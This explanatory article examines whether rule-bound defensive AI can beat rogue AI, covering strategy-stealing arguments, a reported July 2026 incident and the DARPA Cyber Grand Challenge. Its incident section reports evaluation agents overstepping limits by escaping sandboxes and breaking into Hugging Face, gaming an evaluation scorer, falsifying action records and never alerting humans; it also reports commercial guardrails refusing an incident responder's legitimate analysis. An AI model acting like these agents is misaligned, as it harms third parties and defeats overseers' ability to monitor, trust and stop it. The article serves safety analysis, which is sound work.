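# Rule-bound defensive AI against rogue AI that follows no rules

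## The argument that rules put aligned AI at a disadvantage

Defensive AI is the use of AI systems to protect people, computer networks and physical infrastructure, for instance by finding software flaws before criminals do or by cutting off an intruder. AI safety researchers ask how it would fare against a rogue AI, which pursues aims its operators did not authorise and acts outside their control. An aligned defender is a defensive AI system that does what its legitimate operators intend.

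An aligned defender operates under legal, procedural and ethical constraints that stop or slow actions it could otherwise take. In most places it cannot legally break into a stranger's computer, even to remove an attacker. It may have to wait for a person's approval, and it protects only the organisations that have installed it. A rogue AI observes none of these limits. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this a fundamental asymmetry.

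Some of the rules are built into the AI models themselves. A guardrail is a filter or trained refusal that stops a model from helping with requests judged dangerous. A request to analyze an attack can look much like a request to carry one out, so guardrails sometimes hinder defenders too. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its parameters, the numbers learned in training that the model runs on. Anyone with the hardware can run it, nobody can recall it, and a determined user can remove its guardrails.

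People disagree about how much these disadvantages matter, because the defenders should have the large advantage of far outnumbering rogue AIs.

### The case that numbers are enough

The mathematical core of the optimistic argument comes from *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*, by the alignment researcher Jessica Taylor. She considers a game in which n players each pick an action. These actions, together with an unknown feature of the environment, determine each player's share of a prize. The shares are non-negative and add up to 1. The game is symmetric, meaning that swapping players merely swaps their shares, so no player's position is better than another's. Her main theorem concerns a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1. If the coalition knows the other players' policies, it can secure an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k, whatever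 the unknown feature is.

To prove this, suppose k is 100, so that the coalition has 99 of every 100 players. It splits into 99 groups, each as large as the opposing side, and each group independently chooses its actions by the same rule as the opponent. All 100 groups are then the same size and play the same way, so by symmetry each one, including the opponent, expects a 1/100 share. The majority does not need to be better organised than the minority, because only players in the same group have to act together.

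Taylor acknowledged that the majority must know what the minority is doing, and she thought a small coalition could spy on a large one more easily than the reverse. She also noted that a good move in the real world depends on an agent's circumstances, so the majority would have to copy a general way of turning circumstances into resources. She did not know how to infer that from another agent's behaviour. A commenter showed that the guarantee cannot be improved: in some games, coalitions just short of two thirds can get no more than half. Near parity, then, losing a few members may greatly reduce what a coalition can get. At 99% the loss hardly matters, as a coalition slightly below that is still guaranteed 98/99.

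In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) applied the result to AI. He considered a world in which unaligned AI controls 1% of resources and humans control the other 99%. The strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy the AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later how to use it, which suits humans because they do not yet know what they want in the long run. If the assumption holds, Taylor's argument applies and humans end up with 99% of the influence.

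The term "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory and here means copying a strategy. For example, an aligned AI can run the same business as an unaligned one but put the money in a different bank account. Christiano thought the assumption was a good enough approximation to act on, though not strictly true. He added that a real majority can also stop the minority from doing something bad, an option the model leaves out.

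### Which failures come from constraints

Christiano's post lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. Several have little to do with rules, such as the drift of human values between generations. The one he ranks highest is that people may learn to build smart AI without learning to align it, which would leave no aligned defenders to constrain. The entries that concern constraints mostly describe actions a decent agent will not take or things it must spend effort protecting.

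Scruples are the clearest case. People care how they acquire resources, and Christiano accepted that an agent that doesn't care could pull ahead. He wrote that strong scruples probably break the assumption unless the majority can agree to crush anyone unscrupulous. People also spend resources on things other than the future. If the AI puts all its resources into gaining influence and humans put in a tenth of theirs, the AI's share grows from 1% to about 9.2%.

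A defensive AI must also keep people alive and free to make up their own minds. An AI that cares only about paperclips can threaten to release an engineered plague, but a defender cannot usefully make the same threat in return. The paperclip AI can also manipulate the people who instruct the defender. Those people could protect themselves by cutting off contact with one another, but they may well refuse to live like that. Similarly, a group that controls 1% of the world might threaten to destroy it unless they receive half. Christiano had no firm view of how serious such threats are but could imagine them being a big deal. Lukas Finnveden observed in the comments that they fall outside Taylor's theorem, which assumes a prize of fixed size.

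Humans may also find it harder to coordinate. Unaligned AIs may have goals that are easy to write down and therefore easy to bargain over, so they could form one efficient bloc while humans fail to form 99 blocs to match it. Christiano thought lotteries, equitable division and voting rules would largely deal with this problem.

He also worried, though less, about recklessness. An agent that does not care whether the world survives can use productive but dangerous strategies that a careful one must avoid. *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists*, by Wei Dai, a frequent participant in these debates, describes a small game that bears on this. Player A values its own victory at 3, a victory for B at 2 and joint ruin at 0. Player B values its own victory at 3 and everything else at 0. A moves first and has a button that gives it a 60% chance of winning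 and a 40% chance of ruining both. It can press, pass or surrender. If it passes, B gets the same choice, and if both pass, each has an even chance of winning.

The game can be solved by working backwards from B's choice. B would press, because 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 is better than 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A can therefore expect 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from passing, 1.8 from pressing and 2 from giving up, so it gives up. Both players have the same weapon and A has it first, but A still loses because it prefers defeat to ruin. This result depends on A placing a fairly high value on a world run by B. If A valued B's victory at less than 1.8, it would press the button, so the game fits a rivalry between tolerable factions better than a fight against something that would leave nobody alive.

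Christiano expected most of these effects to be small because he thought people's short-term preferences were largely compatible with defending themselves and gathering resources. He said he was not confident of this, and he offered no measurements. He was also judging the effects by their impact on the long-run future. A two-day delay for legal advice may decide the outcome of an intrusion, even though it is negligible over a century.

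### Deference and human error

Wei Dai's main objection to the post was that obedience puts aligned AI at a disadvantage. Many alignment researchers want AI to be corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown by the people in charge of it. But people make mistakes, and an AI that defers to those mistakes will do worse than one that understands people's real goals and pursues them with all its ability. Unaligned AIs can exploit this difference. People also fail to understand complicated plans, so it is unclear how a deferential AI could match a rogue's subtler strategies.

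Christiano replied that he had broader instructions in mind than Wei Dai supposed. The user would tell the AI to make money and make sure the user stays in control of the proceeds, or better still, to acquire influence for later use, rather than to start a car company. The AI would work out the means. It also would not need to observe the rival's plan, because it can use whatever procedure the rival used to find that plan.

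This did not satisfy Wei Dai, who suspected that Christiano used "short-term preferences" narrowly when discussing safety and broadly when discussing competitiveness. Christiano's earlier writing on safety had described much narrower preferences, such as arranging an appointment without inconveniencing anyone. Christiano answered that the narrow versions were steps in training a system and that the finished AI would serve what its users would want on reflection. Wei Dai pointed out that such an AI might resist its user's actual attempt to switch it off if it judged that the user would, on reflection, want it to keep running. Christiano allowed that people may want to enforce corrigibility in all cases for the sake of robustness.

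That last concession is a serious problem for a defender. Christiano's reply works for an AI with a broad mandate and freedom over the means. It does not cover an AI that must get consent for each step, which is how a cautious institution is likely to run one. The disadvantage from deference therefore depends a good deal on how broad a mandate people give the AI and how often they insist on checking.

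### An opponent that hides and strikes first

Taylor's game distributes the shares after everyone has moved, and no player can eliminate another. If elimination is possible, 1% of the resources may be enough. Suppose a rogue AI can kill or disable almost everyone in a single strike that nobody can block. Humans have an equally good strategy, as the assumption requires, because they can destroy the rogue first with overwhelming force. But they can use it only if they know the rogue exists, and a rogue with 1% of the resources has a strong reason to hide early on from those who own the other 99%. The assumption can then hold formally even though only the rogue is able to act. Christiano's remarks on fragility and recklessness touch on this, but his 99% outcome requires a contest that lasts long enough for resources to matter.

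*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?*, an essay in the newsletter The Real AI, describes a scenario exercise in Washington in which the players ran into this problem. The AI in their game went conspicuously rogue, and they had it shut down internationally, even unplugging the servers. The shutdown took a few months. By then a very capable system was hiding on a handful of computers, and the players had switched off every AI that might have competed with it. They largely agreed at the end that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else.

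A tabletop game mostly reflects what its players already believe, but the essay uses it to raise a good question about whether defending AIs would have to be "unencumbered enough" to keep up. People who insist on AIs that carry out simple, predictable orders might lose to an opponent that runs its whole campaign at machine speed.

### Byrnes on why good AI might not be enough

*What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2022), is the most pessimistic treatment. An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with roughly human-level ability or better across most kinds of work. Byrnes argues that in many scenarios even powerful, well-behaved AGIs would fail to stop bad ones that had slipped out of control, and that the usual remedies (better cybersecurity, global coordination, a more resilient society) are unlikely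 to be enough. The remaining options are drastic. Governments or companies could forcibly prevent anyone from building AGI, defend the world with friendly AGIs that are not corrigible and so act without human approval, or build a defence on a massive scale after an AGI had already caused a catastrophe. Byrnes thinks it unlikely that anyone will carry out these measures, and he warns of disaster if they do so imperfectly.

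Byrnes expects the defence to fail partly because people will not trust good AGIs enough to let them act, and because responsible actors will be reluctant to use them aggressively. Law is a similar constraint, though *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* states it most clearly. People could in principle relax all of these constraints. Changing the rules would not remove Byrnes's other reasons, which are that attack may be easier than defence, that defenders run short of resources, and that a successful defence has to prevent bad AGIs from arising. If releasing a pathogen is far easier than protecting a population from it, a defender with no rules still has the harder job.

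The two problems make each other worse. The Effective Altruism Forum analysis notes that a rogue AI can defeat the whole defence by winning in any single domain sufficient for takeover. The defender therefore has to protect every such domain, while the rogue can look for the one where the rules restrict the defender most. The analysis recommends several imperfect layers of defence, following the Swiss cheese model, in which each layer covers gaps in the others. It leaves the overall balance uncertain.

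In a 2023 public debate, the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued more optimistically that good people will use their powerful good AIs to stop bad people's bad ones. Byrnes replied in *Munk AI debate* that this plan fails if nobody knows how to make a powerful AI good. This is the failure Christiano ranked first, and relaxing the rules would not fix it.

### Karnofsky on deploying safe AI early

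In *Racing through a minefield*, Holden Karnofsky (2022) draws a more practical conclusion from similar worries. He divides the developers of powerful AI into the cautious and the incautious, and hopes the cautious will always have enough combined power to contain the rest. They would lose that power if they stopped developing AI, so he wants them to hold a system back until it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe and then deploy it urgently. Safe AI in wide use could find and patch the security holes a rogue AI would need, and help governments watch for dangerous projects. It would also compete with a misaligned system for money and allies, which would hamper that system even if nobody knew it was there.

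Deciding when a system is safe enough is difficult. In theory, a developer should deploy once the risk of holding back exceeds the risk of going ahead, but both risks are hard to estimate, and Karnofsky admits that developers will be inclined to think their own systems safer than other people's. He would still be nervous even if safety added only about 10% to the effort of a project, because so many developers could skip that extra work.

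Delay is itself a disadvantage. Karnofsky's earlier essay *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AIs with no more than human ability could come to outnumber humans and control more resources than they do. The 99 to 1 ratio in Christiano's example is a starting position that may not last.

### The handicaps on each side

Six handicaps on the aligned defender come out of these arguments:

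- Law: a defender may act only where it has authority. It often needs attribution first, which means establishing who or what is responsible for an attack.
- Approval: the time between a system detecting a threat and a human authorising the response is the approval latency. Humans can shorten it with a pre-delegated response, an action they authorise in advance so that the system can take it at once when set conditions are met.
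- Caution: the defender has to care about damage to bystanders, and sometimes the right choice is to do nothing.
- Adoption: institutions are slow to install protection. Patch lag, the time between a fix for a software flaw becoming available and its being installed, is the everyday example.
- Coordination: much of defence is a public good, something that benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it, so each party is tempted to let others pay.
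- Proof: people will want evidence that the defender is safe, and that it has read the situation correctly, before they give it any freedom.

A rogue AI also faces constraints. It needs secrecy, which limits how fast it can grow and how openly its copies can communicate. It is illegitimate, so it cannot go to court or call the police when somebody cheats it, and it must do business through fronts. Its resources are scarce because it has to steal or secretly pay for every computer it runs on.

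Whether numbers make up for the defenders' handicaps depends first on the force ratio, the size of one side divided by the size of the other. If influence is proportional to effort, as in Christiano's example, then at a ratio of 99 to 1 constraints would have to waste nearly 99% of the defenders' effort before the two sides were level. But influence is proportional to effort only if the rogue cannot win outright with one success and the defenders find it early enough to use their numbers. Passive defence does not need this early detection, because it is put in place beforehand and works without anyone detecting, deciding or acting during an attack. The defenders' majority also depends on their AIs not going rogue together, since a thousand copies of one model that all did so at the same time would count for the other side.

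## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

Something close to that last possibility happened in July 2026. About 700 AI agents, nearly all of them copies of one model, escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a command line, to work through a task on its own. Nobody had told these agents to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not realise they had done it until a week later.

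OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a particular software flaw to retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the filters that stop its public products from doing dangerous cyber work. It ran the agents in sandboxes, computing environments that should have cut them off from the internet and from one another. The agents could still fetch software packages through a shared program called Artifactory, made by the company JFrog.

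Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI acknowledged in its 26 August technical report that no model had ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed after they found a way to talk to each other. Most of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. About 5% ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

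### The agents' clock

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

On the evening of 8 July an agent with an impossible task noticed that it could leave notes for other agents in Artifactory and posted a request for help. Three hours later 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents, out of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent with a large computing budget assigned hundreds of tasks, and the agents that accepted them often passed on parts of the work.

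On the morning of 10 July an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet, and shared them with the other agents. For the rest of the day, Hugging Face rejected some of the agents as bots, and some of their requests for access to private datasets went unanswered. These passive defences delayed the agents, although nobody at Hugging Face knew there was an attack.

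At 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, an agent extracted internal data from a Hugging Face server, including more powerful credentials. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in, and over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board in this period took part. At 16:07 an agent ran its own commands on a worker, one of the machines that process uploaded datasets. In under 13 hours the agents went from controlling that one worker to having administrator-level access across several clusters, which are groups of machines that a company runs as a single system. By the end they had run code on 41 workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

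At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, though they suspect an outside process ended the runs. The remaining agents were still copying source code in the early hours of 13 July.

### OpenAI's clock

OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop the attack. Agents had been leaving each other notes in Artifactory since 12 May, during training. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI does not describe any response.

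On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised against stopping the run, saying it wasn't necessary. The agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory the day before.

Late on 4 July the agents' traffic brought Artifactory down. This time the investigators found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI paused some evaluations, rebuilt Artifactory, removed the credential all the agents shared and reported the flaw to JFrog. It resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

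Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the public internet again. The rebuild had erased the old messages, but OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks the first board existed. The model's agents soon set up another board.

OpenAI did not detect the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. It discovered the attack after an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July about a separate intrusion, in which agents were breaking into OpenAI's own research systems. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. Between the alert and the shutdown, agents read 956 stored secrets and created an administrator account for themselves. One agent completed its assigned hacking challenge three minutes before the shutdown began.

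The shutdown took ten days. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July. By 23 July, it had reports that all work with the research model and related models had stopped. It ended training and use of the research model on 25 July. On 29 July, it shut down one more saved version that was still running at low volume.

The lengths below follow mainly from the times OpenAI published.

| Who | From | To | Time taken |
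|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Finding Hugging Face credentials | Obtaining internal data | 19 hours |
| Agents | Obtaining internal data | Running commands on a worker | 11½ hours |
| Agents | Running commands on a worker | Administrator-level access across clusters | Under 13 hours |
| Hugging Face | First loss of internal data | Locking the agents out | About 2½ days |
| OpenAI | Staff first noticing odd behaviour | First shutdowns | About 54 days |
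| OpenAI | Alert of 27 June | First shutdowns | 22 days |
| OpenAI | Alert of 19 July | First shutdowns | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| OpenAI | First shutdowns | Last shutdown | 10 days |

Waiting for approval explains only a small part of OpenAI's delay. On 19 July the wait lasted five and a half hours, long enough for the agents to do a good deal more damage. But on 27 June people saw an alert, understood much of what the agents were doing and let them continue. No law prevented them from stopping the agents, and because OpenAI was running them, it didn't need permission from anyone outside the company. The most damaging mistake was an error of judgement that a defender with no rules could also have made.

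OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals. Automated monitors now read the agents' reasoning and actions, and OpenAI wants them to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. For the most serious alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also building a system to end an evaluation if nobody answers the alert, which would be a pre-delegated response.

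OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made that estimate after learning what to look for. An earlier alert would have achieved little if the people on call had reacted as they did on 27 June. The new presumption in favour of pausing therefore seems at least as important as the better monitoring.

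### Hugging Face's response

Hugging Face caught the intrusion sooner, using AI. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, explains that a language model helps sort the company's security alerts, separating real signals from daily noise. Several of these signals together revealed the attack. On 13 July Hugging Face locked the agents out. It also had to contact the cloud company Modal, because the agents were using a Modal customer's systems as a base. Hugging Face then rebuilt the affected machines and reported the attack to law enforcement.

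By then the agents had been inside for "roughly two and a half days", mostly over a weekend, according to Hugging Face's later account, quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face lists better alerting among its repairs, so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This implies that weekend alerts had not reliably done so before. If that is right, fast detection by AI was of limited use because nobody was on hand to act on it.

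The lockout may also look more effective than it was. Many of the agents had already stopped on 12 July for reasons unrelated to Hugging Face, and message board activity had fallen considerably. If the coordinators had still been running, they might have looked for another way in.

To work out what the agents had done, Hugging Face's staff first sent the logs to leading commercial AI models. This meant submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own computers. This also kept the attackers' data, and the credentials in it, inside the company.

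With GLM-5.2, Hugging Face analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job it says would usually take days. The company's technical timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), gives a later count of about 17,600 recovered actions. Much of the evidence came from the agents' own logs on an outside system. The agents had encrypted many of their commands, and GLM-5.2 helped decipher most of them.

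Guardrails on commercial models hindered Hugging Face's defense, while the attacking model worked without them. A leading AI company had turned off similar filters on that model for a test. Hugging Face did not yet know which model it was facing when it wrote that no usage policy bound the attacker, whichever model it was.

The harm from the refusals is harder to measure. Hugging Face gives no figure for the time it lost, and "hours instead of days" is its own estimate of how long the work would otherwise have taken. It does not blame the refusals for the two and a half days the agents spent inside. The refusals did limited damage because a good enough open-weight model existed and Hugging Face had the hardware and skill to run it. Under the disclosure, one reader asked whether a smaller firm without an expensive server could do the same, and another replied that a few small machines would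 be enough.

Hugging Face adds that this is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and the incident supports that view. OpenAI found afterwards that its production filters, the kind that obstructed Hugging Face's analysts, would have flagged the agents' high-risk work in the tests as unsafe. Removing filters for everyone would help the next responder, but also anyone who wanted to repeat the attack. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and vet in advance a capable model that they can run themselves. Another remedy is a vetted-access programme, in which a provider gives known defenders a less restricted model.

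### How the companies identified the attacker

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it could tell that an autonomous system had carried it out but not whose system it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data.

OpenAI discovered the connection while investigating the break-in to its own systems. On 20 July, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account with an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel the credentials. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face replied that it had already done so, and that OpenAI realised the two companies were looking at the same incident. Hugging Face had found the same outside account in its own investigation, along with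 the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

Each company held part of the evidence. Hugging Face knew what the intruder had taken and had a name that pointed to OpenAI. The name alone would not have proved much, since intruders often work through other people's machines, as these agents did. OpenAI had the agents' files but did not connect them with the news from Hugging Face until the credentials matched. That match was enough for two cooperating companies to act on, though a court might have required more evidence.

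Hugging Face shut the agents out without knowing whose they were. But the agents kept running, and on 19 July agents broke into OpenAI's systems, one group of them using keys left over from the earlier activity. Only the company running the agents could switch them off, so someone had to work out which company that was.

The search was also unusually easy. OpenAI had kept records, wanted to know the answer and voluntarily contacted the victim. If a rogue AI had left its developer's computers or was working for a criminal group, investigators would have nobody to compare findings with.

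### Why agents joined in, and what the few that refused did

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours of finding the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. However, they expected the scorer to read the records of their work and disqualify any agent that had obtained its flag improperly. OpenAI's report largely takes the view that the agents wanted the answers to the test, describing them as trying to cheat by finding solutions online.

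To check this, the investigators used AI to classify the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons: 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. The investigators had no time to check the classifications closely, but both motives were clearly common, so their account differs from OpenAI's mostly in emphasis.

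The agents were also wrong about the scorer. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never built the check the agents were trying to defeat. The agents could have passed by handing in the flags they had generated.

Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but very few changed course. The investigators describe one agent that decided another's uploads were malicious and took no part in the attack. A second chose not to use a key that could have restarted or deleted Hugging Face's machines, but kept using its other stolen credentials. A third gained access to an email account and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It asked the other agents for consent. The agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials and made the first break-in vetoed the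 idea as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system.

None of them alerted a human. A search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it and did not look for one. This matters for the argument from numbers because an agent that quietly declines to attack does nothing to help the defence. A single warning on 9 or 10 July could have ended the incident before the break-in if someone at OpenAI had taken it more seriously than the alert of 27 June.

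There are good reasons to treat these findings as provisional. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and could not question the research model that did most of the work. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and excluded its own response from the inquiry. It had the right to remove non-public information from the published report, although the investigators state that the report notes any removal that matters to their conclusions. The investigators took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

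They needed that access because the roughly 1,300 transcripts were far too long to read by hand. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, did most of the reading. The investigators caught these agents making errors, thought they might be too charitable to the attackers, and could not rule out deliberate deception. In at least 7% of the transcripts, the attacking agents had falsified some records of their actions. All the falsifications the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but subtler ones would have been harder to spot.

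The other accounts are not a fully independent check. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's technical account. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI has not published the prompt it gave the agents, though Wijk and colleagues say the instructions made clear that an agent should use only the intended flaw.

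### How far the case resembles a rogue AI

These agents were rogue in the sense used earlier, but unlike an escaped system, they depended on OpenAI's computers and ran at its expense. When responders finally acted, they could end the runs directly, without having to find the agents on machines around the world.

OpenAI had also removed safeguards that its customers' agents normally have. In a test it designed after the incident, restoring the usual instructions and software made agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure they weren't supposed to touch. The experiments were preliminary, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in the result. If the result holds up, it suggests that the same models would be much less likely to behave this way in an ordinary deployment. It is less reassuring about a developer that leaves out such safeguards or a thief who steals the model.

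The agents' aims also limited the harm. They were trying to pass a test, and the main coordinating agent lost interest in Hugging Face when the attack turned up no connection to its task. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets. Although the agents often tried to get past automated security checks, they very rarely reasoned about hiding from people. A system seeking power might have hidden its access for months, or used it to plant something in the models that other companies download. The incident gives little idea of how well defenders would cope with such a system.

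The phrase "follows no rules" does not quite fit these agents either, because they invented procedures to avoid interfering with each other's work, including "hold" and "veto" messages. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. The procedures often failed, and at least one agent complained in its reasoning that somebody had overwritten its work despite a hold. Approval could also be extremely fast because the agents did not have to wait for a person. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came.

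Both companies stress the speed of the attack, but neither compared it with the speed of human hackers. Hugging Face recovered 17,600 actions spread over about four and a half days, or roughly 160 an hour. Ten people each entering a command every four minutes would nearly match that rate. The true total was probably higher, and a human team would need sleep and could not try hundreds of approaches at once. Still, a skilled team might also have gone from one machine to several clusters in a day. The case shows that agents can keep up a complex intrusion over a weekend without human direction, but it does not establish how much faster they are than people.

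The attack also does not test whether defenders can win by numbers. Tens of thousands of other agents were in the same evaluations, but none was assigned to defend anything. OpenAI had overwhelming power over the attackers but left it unused for weeks because it did not see the need to act. That same weakness lets a small, hidden opponent beat a much larger one, and it was present here even though the attackers had barely tried to hide.

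Later reports make the July attack look less like a freak event. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* describes an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 that published a malicious software package during a test. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them, a security scanner, exposed credentials that the agent used to get into a security company's infrastructure.

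By early October 2026 OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its misaligned models might have reached their systems, according to El Balad's Arabic-language news report *وكلاء OpenAI يخرجون عن السيطرة*. OpenAI emphasised that a notice did not mean that agents had seen private information or breached anything. Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics firm, separately reported that OpenAI's agents had reached data belonging to 55 organisations, including the US Department of Education. The firm relied only on public evidence and could not tell whether the agents had seen anything sensitive, partly because some records no longer existed. OpenAI replied that most of the activity it had reviewed was routine research, such as reading public web pages. Asymmetric dates the activity from March to September. If those dates are right, some of the agents' unauthorised activity began before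 OpenAI's staff first noticed the message board, and some continued after the July shutdowns.

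## Contests between automated attackers and defenders

The attack on Hugging Face provides little evidence of how machine defenders fare against machine attackers. Contests can provide more, because the organisers define success and the handicap a rule imposes can be measured. The rule they have measured best is availability, which requires a defender to keep its service running properly while protecting it. An intruder has no such duty. The same rule applies outside contests, since a hospital that shuts down its records system to keep a hacker out causes some of the harm the hacker might have caused.

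### How the Cyber Grand Challenge scored a patch

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas in August 2016. Seven systems competed without human help. Each ran its own copies of the same network services, which contained planted flaws. Each had to find the flaws, patch its own copies and attack its rivals'. The final lasted 96 rounds and used 82 services, usually 15 at a time.

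Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain the scoring, which they helped to design. In each round a team's points for a service were:

points = 100 × availability × security × evaluation

The availability score ranged from 0 to 1 and fell if a patched service failed tests that the original passed, ran more than 5% slower, or used more than 5% extra memory. The security score was 2 if no rival broke into the service that round and 1 if any did. The evaluation score rose from 1 to 2 with the number of rivals the team successfully attacked, so a team that only defended could earn at most half the maximum.

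Installing a patch took the service offline for one round, which reduced availability, and therefore the score, to zero. The designers wanted to imitate real organisations, where downtime is expensive.

Suppose a team makes no attacks of its own and runs a flawed service with ten rounds left. Left unpatched, the service earns 200 points a round if nobody breaks in and 100 if somebody does. With a perfect patch, the team loses 200 points in the round it installs the patch and gains 100 in every later round in which a rival would have broken in. Patching therefore raises the team's score only if it prevents more than two rounds of successful attacks. The table compares three policies. The last column uses the rate from the final, where competitors broke into 20 of the 82 services, and assumes that attacks start in the first round and continue.

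| Policy | Rival breaks in from round one | Nobody breaks in | Average at the final's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never patch | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,756 |
| Patch in round one | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Patch after the first break-in | 1,700 | 2,000 | 1,927 |

Waiting for a break-in before patching is the best policy here, and Price and colleagues likewise conclude that patching only in response to attacks would have scored higher in the final. The case for waiting is stronger when the patch reduces availability. If it halves availability, the service earns 100 points a round, which is no better than leaving the attackers in.

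This depends on break-ins doing little damage. In the game, a break-in halves one round's points, the team learns of it, and a patch ends it. If one break-in instead wiped out the service's points for all ten rounds, waiting would average 1,512 points and patching at once would still earn 1,800. A rogue AI that can win with one success, or hide after getting in, is closer to this second case. The scoring therefore measures lost availability well but probably understates the value of early patching against such an opponent.

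The competitors responded to the penalties. Interviews after the final suggested that some teams had put off patching, or avoided patching a service twice, because of the lost round. Most teams left out network filters, which might have blocked attacks, partly because they could not predict how much the filters would slow their services. At least two teams badly slowed their services with faulty patches. Computerworld reported that Rubeus, a system built by the defence company Raytheon, slowed down after patching a flaw.

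Attackers had more freedom than defenders, because a failed attack carried no penalty and a team could launch up to ten a round against each service of each rival. One team designed its attacks to keep using up the victim's processor time after they had scored, which could slow the victim's other services and make them less available. The team did not check whether this worked. Defenders also found a trick with little downside. One team put a decoy flaw in most of its patches, and several rivals wasted attacks on it.

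### How Mayhem won after it stopped responding

After an audit, DARPA (2016) confirmed that Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, had won. Mayhem had been out of action for much of the final. Dark Reading's *Team with Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest* reports that it crashed more than halfway through. *the only winning move* (2016), a round-by-round analysis of DARPA's data, puts the idle period at roughly the last 30 rounds and attributes it to Mayhem taking too long to receive data.

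Mayhem finished with 270,042 points, ahead of Xandra with 262,036. The same analysis estimates that an entrant that did nothing from the start would have scored 258,500, enough for third place and $750,000.

The breakdown did little damage to Mayhem's score. Mayhem earned 80,467 points in the last 30 rounds even though it had stopped working. Only Xandra earned more, by 1,740 points, and the other five systems earned less while still working. Mayhem may have benefited from patches it had installed earlier.

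Good patches and attacks still beat inaction by a wide margin. Mayhem built its lead while it was working, scoring about 460 to 820 points more than the imaginary idle entrant in each round from 9 to 22. However, five of the seven systems failed to beat the idle entrant overall.

The estimate for the idle entrant may also be too high, because it counts only attacks that succeeded against at least one real competitor. Some attacks that failed against patched services might have worked on an unpatched one. The analysis takes DARPA's scores as given. Still, a defender that has to keep a service running needs to be fairly competent before its interventions do more good than harm.

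### The 2025 attack-and-defence study

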